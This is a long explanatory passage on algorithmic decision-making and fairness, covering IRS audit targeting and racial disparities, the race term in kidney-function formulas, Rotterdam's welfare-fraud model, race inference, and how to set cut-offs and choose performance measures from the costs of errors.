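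Auditing an EITC claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. If the IRS selected audits based on total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits, the share of audits in the more expensive group would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average cost would rise from about $33 to $345. But the average underreported tax found would also rise, from $5,952 to $10,164, so the IRS would find about $4,200 more per audit for an extra $310.

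The choice between A and B also arises here. The new target finds more money per audit, but the average return per dollar of cost falls from roughly $180 to $30. Without more money or experienced staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants. Elzayn and colleagues also simulated keeping the number of expensive audits fixed. The share of Black taxpayers selected under the new target then rose, but stayed below the share under the credit target.

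None of these calculations includes what people do after an audit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Specific Indirect Effects of Audits*, Hertz, Sarzosa and colleagues (2026) studied self-employed people who had claimed large deductions for certain expenses. The IRS had randomly exempted some of them from audit selection, which gave the researchers a comparison group. They found that an audit led people to report about $1,000 more in tax each year for the next four years. If B belonged to this group, the expected gain from auditing B would rise from $6,000 to about $10,000. This result may not apply to people who claim credits but have no business. Elzayn and colleagues warn that an audit can discourage such people from claiming benefits they qualify for.

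The IRS also has reasons to focus on credits. It can stop a wrong payment before it goes out, which is usually easier than collecting hidden tax later, and about two-thirds of EITC audits took place before the refund. No law requires the IRS to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax, but it has faced political pressure to do so. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), reports about improper EITC payments led Congress and government watchdogs to push for more audits of claimants. That pressure may continue, as the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*).

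### Counting people who did not reply

The IRS also judged its selection system by the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that lead to no additional revenue. A low rate is supposed to show that the IRS is choosing the right people, but it could hide the system's mistakes because an audit also counts as leading to a change when the person did not reply or did not send enough evidence.

Suppose the IRS sends letters to 100 claimants. It confirms errors in 40 claims, finds 20 correct and hears nothing from the other 40 claimants. Its no-change rate is 20%, but among the claims it checked, the rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. If the IRS treats the low rate as a success and uses these results to plan more audits, it may choose people who are unlikely to reply instead of people who have broken the rules.

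This could also increase the racial gap. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) recommended calculating the rate both with and without these cases, and using other measures such as the money protected. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations. GAO still listed them as open in July 2026, although its latest updates on them were from January 2025.

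### How the IRS responded

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparities in 2023 and promised to change how the agency selected EITC claimants for audit. The clearest change was a 53% fall in the number of audits started by the division responsible for most EITC audits, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024. These figures come from *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS.

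A reduction like this means fewer Black claimants are audited, but it does not necessarily make selection more equal. If both 2014 audit rates fell by 53%, the rate for Black claimants would drop from 3.00% to 1.41%, and the rate for others from 1.04% to 0.49%. The gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.92 percentage points, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely as others to be audited.

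The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots:

- **Pilot 1** uses machine learning to find people who are not eligible for the refundable credits they claimed. The IRS expected it to start in the 2025 fiscal year and produce results about a year later.
- **Pilot 2** uses machine learning to find claimants whose business expenses look wrong, and audits them by post. It began in August 2024, and the IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025.

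The first pilot is meant to improve predictions of the same kind of error. In the 2014 data, even perfect predictions of overclaimed credits would have left a gap of 1.08 points. The second pilot is closer to the change that Elzayn and colleagues studied, and postal audits could make it much cheaper. But it checks claimed expenses, not unreported income, so it tests only part of a total-tax target.

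TIGTA criticised the IRS for not setting measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. IRS officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of an audit, whatever their demographic group. TIGTA replied that it was unclear how the agency would measure noncompliance by race. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

The agency promised to report the pilot results publicly, and in December 2024 it still expected to give an update soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* (2024). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published results from either pilot. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration put the Treasury's equity team on leave in January 2025, and that the administration's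 order ending diversity programmes had probably stalled work on audit bias.

Staff cuts have also made it harder to change the target. The IRS opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. FedScoop reports that an IRS official told GAO the agency might shelve a model for selecting audits because it might no longer have the staff to carry them out. Others warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training new models. In September, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income taxpayers were the least likely to be audited.

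## Drawing the categories for outcomes and people

The tax classifier that left out high earners separated people who had underreported more than $200 from everyone else. Designers draw a boundary like this whenever they turn a quantity into classes. They also divide people into groups, both to describe them to the model and to check whether its results are fair. Either choice can create, reverse or hide a gap between groups.

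### Where an outcome class begins

In the invented city, the label is a yes when an investigation finds an overpayment of more than $500. Suppose the files for 1,000 northern and 1,000 southern applications contain these amounts:

| Overpayment found | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **$500 or less, or none** | 930 | 870 |
| **$501 to $2,000** | 30 | 110 |
| **More than $2,000** | 40 | 20 |
| **Share above $500** | 7% | 13% |
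| **Share above $2,000** | 4% | 2% |

With the boundary at $500, southern applicants look almost twice as risky as northern ones. At $2,000 they look half as risky, although nobody's overpayment has changed. The city should compare the groups at several boundaries before choosing one, and be able to justify its choice.

Predicting the amount avoids this problem in training, as it did for tax audits, but many decisions still need a cutoff. A doctor who has a number for a patient's kidney function must decide how low it has to be before the patient needs a transplant.

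### The race term in the kidney formula

Healthy kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Measuring their filtering rate directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly it leaves the body, so doctors usually estimate the rate from the creatinine in a blood sample. They call this estimate eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), and a lower number means worse kidney function. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR is 20 or below.

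In 1999, researchers added a term to the formula that raised the result for Black patients. In earlier studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function, which some researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. Critics say such corrections generally lack a sound scientific basis, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the term added 21.2% to a Black patient's result in one widely used formula and 15.9% in another.

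For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula and its 2021 replacement are as follows (^ means "to the power of"):

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For two 50-year-old men with a creatinine level of 3.7, one Black and one White, the 2009 formula gives 20.7 for the Black man and 17.9 for the White man, so only the White man can start to build up waiting time. The 2021 formula gives both men 19.1. The race term in the 2009 formula delayed the start of waiting time for Black patients whose result without it would have been between about 17.3 and 20.

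Doctors were also unsure how to apply the term to multiracial patients, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations compared 26 approaches and recommended the 2021 formula. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, the US transplant network banned race terms in July 2022. In January 2023 the network began to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whose old records showed a result above 20 with the term and 20 or below without it.

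By June 2025, more than 21,000 Black candidates had received such a credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly.

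Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit, and missing records may be part of the reason. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 received a credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

### What the new formula gets wrong

The developers of the 2021 formula compared several versions with directly measured kidney function in 4,050 people. The median errors, in eGFR units, were:

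| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| **2009, with the race term** | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| **2009, with the term deleted** | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| **2021, creatinine only** | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| **2021, creatinine and cystatin C** | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Removing race from the creatinine formula widened the gap between the groups' errors and reversed the direction of the error for Black patients. A low estimate of kidney function can bring earlier treatment, but it can also rule out medicines that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) argues for keeping the race term, partly because the new formula would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults.

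Much of this conflict comes from relying on creatinine alone. Doctors can also measure cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and the task force recommended using it more often to confirm results. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of several studies, found that formulas using both substances had the same average error for Black and other participants, though the figure for Black participants was imprecise.

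This evidence does not show which formula is most accurate near the transplant cut-off, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the developers' test had a measured rate below 30. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 formula unevenly.

### When a group adjustment makes up for poorer data

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools. But including race in a tool can also correct for a group's worse records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied the risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, of whom 69.1% were Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the disease (5.9% compared with 8.4%)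 and more likely not to know their family history, although they developed the disease slightly more often.

A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably because many Black participants with affected relatives were in the "no known history" group. A model without race gives "no known history" the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race and let the weight on family history differ between the groups, the Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model ranked people by risk only slightly better overall, so the main benefit was better calibration.

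A designer considering a group term should therefore ask what it stands in for and whether something else could be measured directly. Cystatin C can largely replace race in the kidney formula. For colorectal cancer, clinics could collect better family histories, but removing race before they do could mean less screening for Black patients. Zink and colleagues add that a race term may do harm if the label is biased, as medical costs were in the hospital software.

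### Gaps that appear when groups are crossed

Groups also matter for testing, even if the model never uses them. Suppose the invented city looks at 1,000 applicants who had no overpayment, 250 in each combination of sex and birthplace, and calculates the share its system flagged by mistake:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Born in the country** | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| **Born abroad** | 30% | 10% | 20% |
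| **All** | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Women born abroad face three times the rate of women born in the country, but a report by sex alone or by birthplace alone would show no gap.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five age bands, six regions of origin and ten districts make 600 groups, so the city would have, on average, fewer than two of these applicants in each. Even in a group of 25 with a true rate of 20%, the system could easily flag from two to eight people by chance. The city has to decide in advance which combinations matter most, for example by asking caseworkers and applicants who has had trouble with the system before.

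### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model scored each recipient, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some had to show bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and its code. It also obtained the training data by accident.

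The label "yes fraud" included both deliberate violations and honest mistakes. The 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood and children, and about 20 concerned language. Others were caseworkers' opinions, such as comments on a person's appearance. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) notes that the inputs also covered perseverance and the ability to handle pressure, but not how much benefit a person had received or whether they met the conditions for it.

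Some categories had no clear meaning. The city had codes for 265 languages, but it recorded many people's language as "0" and could not explain why. These people were overrepresented among those with high scores. Caseworkers were less likely to write comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch. In one profile that Lighthouse Reports tested, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

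To isolate the effect of a trait, the journalists made two copies of the training data, for example one in which everyone was a woman and one in which everyone was a man. They ran both through the model and counted how many people scored above the cut-off. They did the same for combinations of traits:

| Profiles compared | How much more often the model flagged the first |
|---|---|
| **Women and men** | 1.25 times |
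| **People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch** | 2.2 times |
| **Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite traits** | Almost 3 times |
| **Migrant mothers and single Dutch men** | More than 5 times |

The last comparison shows a larger difference partly because it changes many traits at once and compares two extremes. Even so, checking one trait at a time would have given little idea of how large the difference was. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam's code included checks for sex, age, district and relationship status, but the city never ran them.

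The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not compare error rates or tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. But they found serious faults in the training data. About half the people in it had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

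In 2021 the city removed sex and spoken Dutch from the inputs but kept the number of children and the mother's age when she first gave birth. According to a WIRED article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the city paused the model that year after outside auditors warned of biased results and found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have spotted the problem before launch by comparing the list of inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which had long treated migrant mothers with suspicion. This comparison requires no data about individuals, though it cannot measure an input's effect.

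### Groups that nobody recorded

Lighthouse Reports used language as a proxy for ethnicity. The proxy is rough because a recent arrival from the United States may speak no Dutch, and a Dutch-born child of migrants may speak only Dutch.

Researchers in the United States often infer race from names and addresses. Elzayn and colleagues did this in their study of tax audits, using *Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding* (BIFSG). Suppose 40% of people with a person's surname are Black, the person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are twice as likely as others to live in the person's neighbourhood. The odds that this person is Black are (0.4 × 3 × 2) to 0.6, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, first names, surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated.

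These probabilities can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance. An analyst counts everyone in the first set as Black and everyone in the second as not Black, so 400 of the 2,000 are in the wrong group. The effect depends on why audit rates differ:

| What the audit rate depends on | True rates, Black and other taxpayers | Estimated rates |
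|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 3.0% and 1.0% | 2.6% and 1.4% |
| **Neighbourhood** | 2.6% and 1.4% | 3.0% and 1.0% |

In the second row, the tax agency audits 3% of people in the first set and 1% of people in the second, regardless of race. The analyst sees only names, addresses and audits, so cannot tell which row is closer to the truth.

This is why Elzayn and colleagues reported the racial gap in audit rates as a range. They checked their assumptions on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records. When they used an existing method with weaker assumptions, they could not tell which group the tax agency audited more.

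Researchers also have to choose how to categorize self-reported race. Participants in the cancer study could tick several boxes, and Zink and colleagues counted anyone who ticked Black as Black, but counted people as White only if they ticked White alone.

### Whether to collect sensitive data

Without data on group membership, an agency may be unable to tell whether its system treats groups differently. Elzayn and colleagues noted in 2024 that federal law required many US agencies to assess their algorithms for disparities, but that the agencies' records often didn't include race.

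The argument against collecting such data is that agencies have used it to target people. Van Schie and colleagues list several Dutch examples. The immigration service used the birthplaces and nationalities of company owners to predict tax fraud and illegal immigration. A tax-fraud database recorded nationality, donations to mosques and whether people had a "non-western appearance". Such data can also leak. Rotterdam refused to give Lighthouse Reports its training data, but then sent charts in a web file whose code contained real records, without names or postcodes.

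Inferring race doesn't remove the danger, because anyone with names and addresses can use the same method to target people, and those people may never know which group they were put in. A safer option is to collect the data only for testing, from a sample of applicants, and keep it away from caseworkers and the model. In the invented city, about 300 honest applicants per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between mistaken-flag rates of 20% and 30%. A separate office could ask applicants to volunteer the information. Those who distrust the city most may refuse, so the office should also check whether the system flags a larger share of those who decline than of those who answer.

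## Setting the cut-off and measuring performance

The invented city set its threshold at 0.15 because that gave its investigators about 250 cases a month. Its officials never compared the harm of investigating a blameless applicant with the harm of missing an overpayment, although any threshold implies a judgment about how the two compare. An institution can instead start with that comparison and use it to calculate the threshold.

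### Deriving the cut-off from the cost of mistakes

Suppose a clinic has a model that estimates each patient's chance of having a disease, and uses it to decide who gets a scan. Scanning a healthy patient is a false alarm, and not scanning a patient who has the disease is a miss. For a patient whose chance of having the disease is *p*:

expected cost of scanning = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

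expected cost of not scanning = *p* × cost of a miss

The clinic should scan when the first cost is no higher than the second, which gives the rule:

scan if *p* ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. The cut-off depends only on this ratio, so the units don't matter. By the same formula, the city's cut-off of 0.15 would suit officials who thought a missed overpayment was about 5.7 times as bad as a needless investigation (0.85 ÷ 0.15).

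The clinic has 1,000 patients: 100 with an 80% risk, 200 with a 40% risk and 700 with a 5% risk. If these risks are correct, about 195 patients have the disease (80 + 80 + 35). Counting a false alarm as 1 point and a miss as 9, the possible policies compare like this:

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total errors | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scan nobody** | 0 | 195 | 195 | 80.5% | 1,755 |
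| **Cut-off of 0.5** | 20 | 115 | 135 | 86.5% | 1,055 |
| **Cut-off of 0.1** | 140 | 35 | 175 | 82.5% | 455 |
| **Scan everyone** | 805 | 0 | 805 | 19.5% | 805 |

The cut-off of 0.5 has the highest accuracy but costs more than twice as much as the cut-off of 0.1. It also costs more than scanning everyone, which requires no model.

A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, yet it is often the default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the machine learning library scikit-learn, warns that the library's default of 0.5 is most likely not the best choice for a given task.

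The cost of a mistake here means how much worse things turn out than if the institution had made the right decision about the same person. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies this idea to detaining defendants before trial, which has a cost even when it prevents a crime. Suppose a detention costs 1 and preventing a crime is worth 2. Releasing someone who then commits a crime costs 2 − 1 = 1, because detaining that person would have cost 1. Detaining someone who would not have committed a crime also costs 1, so the correct cut-off is 50%. Using 2 as the cost of a miss in the formula would wrongly give 33%.

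Costs can also vary from case to case. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs it $20 because this annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%.

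The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. If the clinic's model scored the 200 patients with a 40% risk at 0.08, the clinic would scan none of them at a cut-off of 0.1, and the cost would return to 1,055. The clinic should then correct the scores or choose the cut-off by trying several on past cases.

### When the number of places is fixed

If the clinic can do only 150 scans, capacity sets the cut-off. The clinic scans the 100 patients at 80% risk and 50 of the 200 at 40% risk. It could choose those 50 by lot. This finds 100 cases, with 50 false alarms and 95 misses, for a total penalty of 905 points.

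Error costs are still useful here because they put a value on extra capacity. Each further scan of a patient at 40% risk would reduce the total cost by an average of 3 points (0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1). Error costs also show when further scans would do more harm than good. A clinic with 500 scans should leave 200 of them unused rather than fill every place, since each scan of a patient at 5% risk adds an average of half a point to the total cost (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9).

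An institution with too few places may gain more by adding places than by improving its model. Suppose a better model could split the 200 patients at 40% risk into 100 at 60% and 100 at 20%. The clinic's 150 scans would then find 110 cases instead of 100. With the old model and 50 more scans, it would find 120. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) shows mathematically that expanding access can bring much larger gains for the money, even when predictions explain very little of what happens to people. The result applies only where the intervention is a benefit, the planner knows the costs and the prediction problem is well specified, so it doesn't justify more tax audits or detentions. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical analysis and a real case. Neither paper implies that adding places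 is always the better use of money.

Limited places also make people more likely to disagree about the right policy. In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues contrast diabetes screening with college admissions. A health system could screen everyone, so it can decide about each patient separately. A college that admits one applicant has to turn away another, and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against the diversity of the class.

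### What common performance measures leave out

Choosing a performance measure also means choosing error costs, even if nobody mentions them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, bring together results showing that many common measures are averages of the cost of a model's mistakes, calculated for different cost ratios. The measures differ in which ratios they include and how much weight each one gets:

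| Measure | A model does well if | What the measure leaves out | Error costs it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | It makes few mistakes at one cut-off | Which kind of mistake it makes | A miss and a false alarm are equally bad |
| **Precision among the top cases** | Most of the people selected have the outcome | Whether the number of places is right | Any ratio gives the same ranking of models, if the number of places is fixed |
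| **AUC** | People with the outcome get higher scores than people without it | Whether the scores are correct as probabilities | A mix of ratios that depends on the model's own scores |
| **Brier score** | Its probabilities are close to what happens | Which cut-offs anyone would use | Every cut-off from 0 to 1 counts equally |
| **Log loss** | Its probabilities are close to what happens, especially near 0 and 1 | Which cut-offs anyone would use | Very unequal costs get extra weight |
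| **Net benefit** | It leads to good decisions at a chosen cut-off | Performance at other cut-offs | The ratio that the cut-off implies |

Precision among the top-ranked people is a suitable measure when the number of places is fixed. If two models each select 150 patients and one finds 10 more cases, it also has 10 fewer misses and 10 fewer false alarms, so it is better however the two errors are weighted. But precision is misleading when the number of places has not been decided. It is 80% for the clinic's 100 riskiest patients and 53% for the 300 riskiest, although scanning 300 is the better policy.

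The clinic's model has an AUC of 0.85, whatever cut-off the clinic chooses. If a programming error divided every score by ten, the AUC would still be 0.85, but nobody would reach the cut-off of 0.1 and the clinic would miss all 195 cases.

The AUC weighs misses against false alarms in ratios that no doctor chose and that change with the model. Flores and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand's 2009 result that the AUC of a calibrated model averages the loss from its decisions over cut-offs placed at the model's own scores. Seventy percent of the clinic's patients have a score of 0.05, so that cut-off, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, gets 70% of the weight. Another 20% goes to a cut-off of 0.4, where a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the last 10% goes to a cut-off of 0.8, where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

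The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, so no other prediction scores better on average than the true probability. For a patient with a 5% risk, predicting 5% gives an expected score of 0.0475, while predicting either 0% or 10% gives 0.05. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is the same for all three predictions. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

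*Net benefit* counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad they are:

net benefit = (cases found ÷ *n*) − (false alarms ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *t* is the cut-off. At the clinic's cut-off of 0.1, the weight is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. Scanning the top 300 patients has a net benefit of 0.144, as good as finding 144 cases per 1,000 with no false alarms. Scanning everyone gives 0.106, scanning only the top 100 gives 0.078, and scanning nobody gives 0. If the clinic had capacity for only 150 scans, it could achieve 0.094. Singh, Shah and Vickers call the net benefit under such a limit the *realized net benefit* in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*.

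A model for ovarian tumours shows how much these measures can differ in practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 894 women due for surgery, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Doctors can use the model to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a cut-off of 10%. It had a high AUC of 0.91. Compared with giving everyone advanced surgery, it would have spared 296 women an unnecessary operation but missed 20 malignant tumours. If each miss counts as nine unnecessary operations, the gain is 296 − 180 = 116, or about 13 unnecessary operations avoided per 100 women. This gain is worthwhile, but it can't be calculated from the AUC alone.

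The model's probabilities were also too low, since 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected this, accuracy and most other classification measures got worse, so a developer who judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it. Accuracy fell because the higher probabilities put more women above the 10% cut-off, which added false alarms, and a false alarm lowers accuracy as much as a missed cancer does.

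### How researchers evaluate models

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check which measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, 55.8% at ICML (general machine learning) and 61.3% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy. At CHIL (health), 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15%.

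They argue that this is a poor match for real decisions. In most uses, they say, an institution can decide about each person separately but does not know the exact error costs when it chooses a model. Accuracy assumes a single known ratio of error costs, and AUC suits cases where places are limited and their number varies from one use to the next.

The survey is good evidence of what researchers report, since a stronger language model gave similar results and Flores and colleagues checked a handful of papers by hand. It is weaker evidence of a mismatch, partly because they left the type of decision out of their summary, as it was harder for the language model to judge. Many papers also test a method on standard data without applying it to a particular decision. And places are often limited in the systems that cause most concern, such as tax audits and care programmes.

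As a remedy, they propose averaging the cost of decisions only over cut-offs that someone might reasonably use. This answers an objection by Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, that the ordinary Brier score includes cut-offs no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues tried it on models that predict breast cancer, for which experts recommend preventive treatment with tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, tuned for decisions near 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared (0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others). When they averaged only over cut-offs between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, with costs about 18% lower than the rest. This is a single dataset, but it shows that the choice of measure can change which model ranks best.

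Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting several measures rather than one overall score: AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of cut-offs, and the spread of predicted risks among people with and without the outcome. Net benefit is the most informative of these for someone deciding whether to use a system, because it shows whether the model improves on treating everyone alike. The other measures help explain a disappointing result.

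### Why one cut-off gives groups different error rates

Suppose the clinic's 1,000 patients all come from the north of the city, and it also has 1,000 patients from the south. The disease is equally common in both places, but the southern patients' risks are less spread out. With a cut-off of 0.1 for everyone, the results are:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients scanned** | 100 at 80% risk, 200 at 40% | 500 at 35% risk |
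| **Patients not scanned** | 700 at 5% risk | 500 at 4% risk |
| **Patients with the disease** | 195 | 195 |
| **False positive rate** | 17% | 40% |
| **False negative rate** | 18% | 10% |

Healthy southern patients are more than twice as likely as healthy patients elsewhere to get a needless scan, although the clinic applies the same standard to everyone and the risk estimates are correct. The model has less information about southern patients, so it puts many healthy people in the same risk band as sick people. Differences in base rates can have a similar effect.

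Separate cut-offs could make the false positive rates equal, but the clinic would then treat people with similar risks differently. It could lower the southern rate to 17% by leaving about 285 patients with a 35% risk unscanned, which would miss about 100 more cases. Or it could raise the northern rate to 40% by scanning about 195 patients with a 5% risk, nearly all of them healthy. The first option would add about 710 points to the total cost and the second about 100. Better information about southern patients might narrow the gap without adding missed cases or unnecessary scans.

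The diabetes survey described earlier shows the same pattern. A single cut-off of 1.5% would miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that cut-offs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both miss rates 0.7%. A White patient with a 1% risk would then get a test expected to do more harm than good, and an Asian patient with a 2% risk would not get a test expected to help.

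Corbett-Davies and Goel made a similar calculation for defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded rate of rearrest for violent offences was 21% for Black defendants and 12% for White defendants. They supposed that the right cut-off for detention was a 25% risk. Equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own explanation.) Under those cut-offs, a court would detain a White defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

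These calculations are a strong argument against using separate cut-offs merely to equalise error rates, but only where the scores measure the right thing equally well in each group. Broward County's scores predict arrests, so two people with the same score may not be equally dangerous. The argument also assumes that a given mistake does equal harm in both groups. If a needless scan did southern patients twice as much harm, perhaps because more of them would lose a day's pay, the formula would give them a cut-off of 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18%. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harms can justify separate cut-offs. Paying patients for lost wages would be simpler and would avoid the legal objections to different cut-offs for different ethnic groups.

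### Choosing and recording the costs

Developers sometimes use a statistic to choose the cut-off, commonly the *Youden index*, which adds the share of sick people flagged to the share of healthy people not flagged. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising it implies a cut-off equal to the base rate. At the clinic, that would be 19.5%, which implies that a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio would change whenever the disease became more or less common, even if the harm to each patient stayed the same.

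The clinic should ask people instead. "How many people would you scan to find one case?" is easier to answer than a question about how much worse one error is than the other. Someone who answers ten accepts nine false alarms for each case found, which means a cut-off of 10%. Patients can also answer for themselves. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

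Doctors know what happens when they miss a disease, but they may know little about what a false alarm does to someone's work or family. The clinic should therefore consult patients who had needless scans as well as patients whose disease went undetected. The invented city should likewise consult applicants who were investigated and cleared, as well as its fraud investigators. An institution is likely to underestimate the harm from one kind of mistake if the people it affects have no say.

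People will give different answers. Doctors from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues cut-offs from 5% to 40% for the ovarian tumour model, which means some considered a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm and others only 1.5 times as bad. Such disagreement matters only if it changes who is selected. At the clinic, ratios of 4 and 15 lead to the same 300 scans because no patient's risk lies between the two corresponding cut-offs. Where the answers change the selection, someone with the authority to choose between them should do so openly.

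A useful record of the decision would include:

- the action that follows a flag, and what each kind of mistake does to the person
- the chosen cost ratio, the range of answers, and who gave them
- the cut-off this implies, and the capacity limit if that sets a higher one
- the number of false alarms and misses expected at the chosen cut-off and at both ends of the range
- who can change the ratio, and what would be a reason to do so.

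*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* follows part of this advice. It fixes its main range of cut-offs in advance, from 5% to 30%, and states that a 5% cut-off treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30% cut-off as about 2.3 times as bad.

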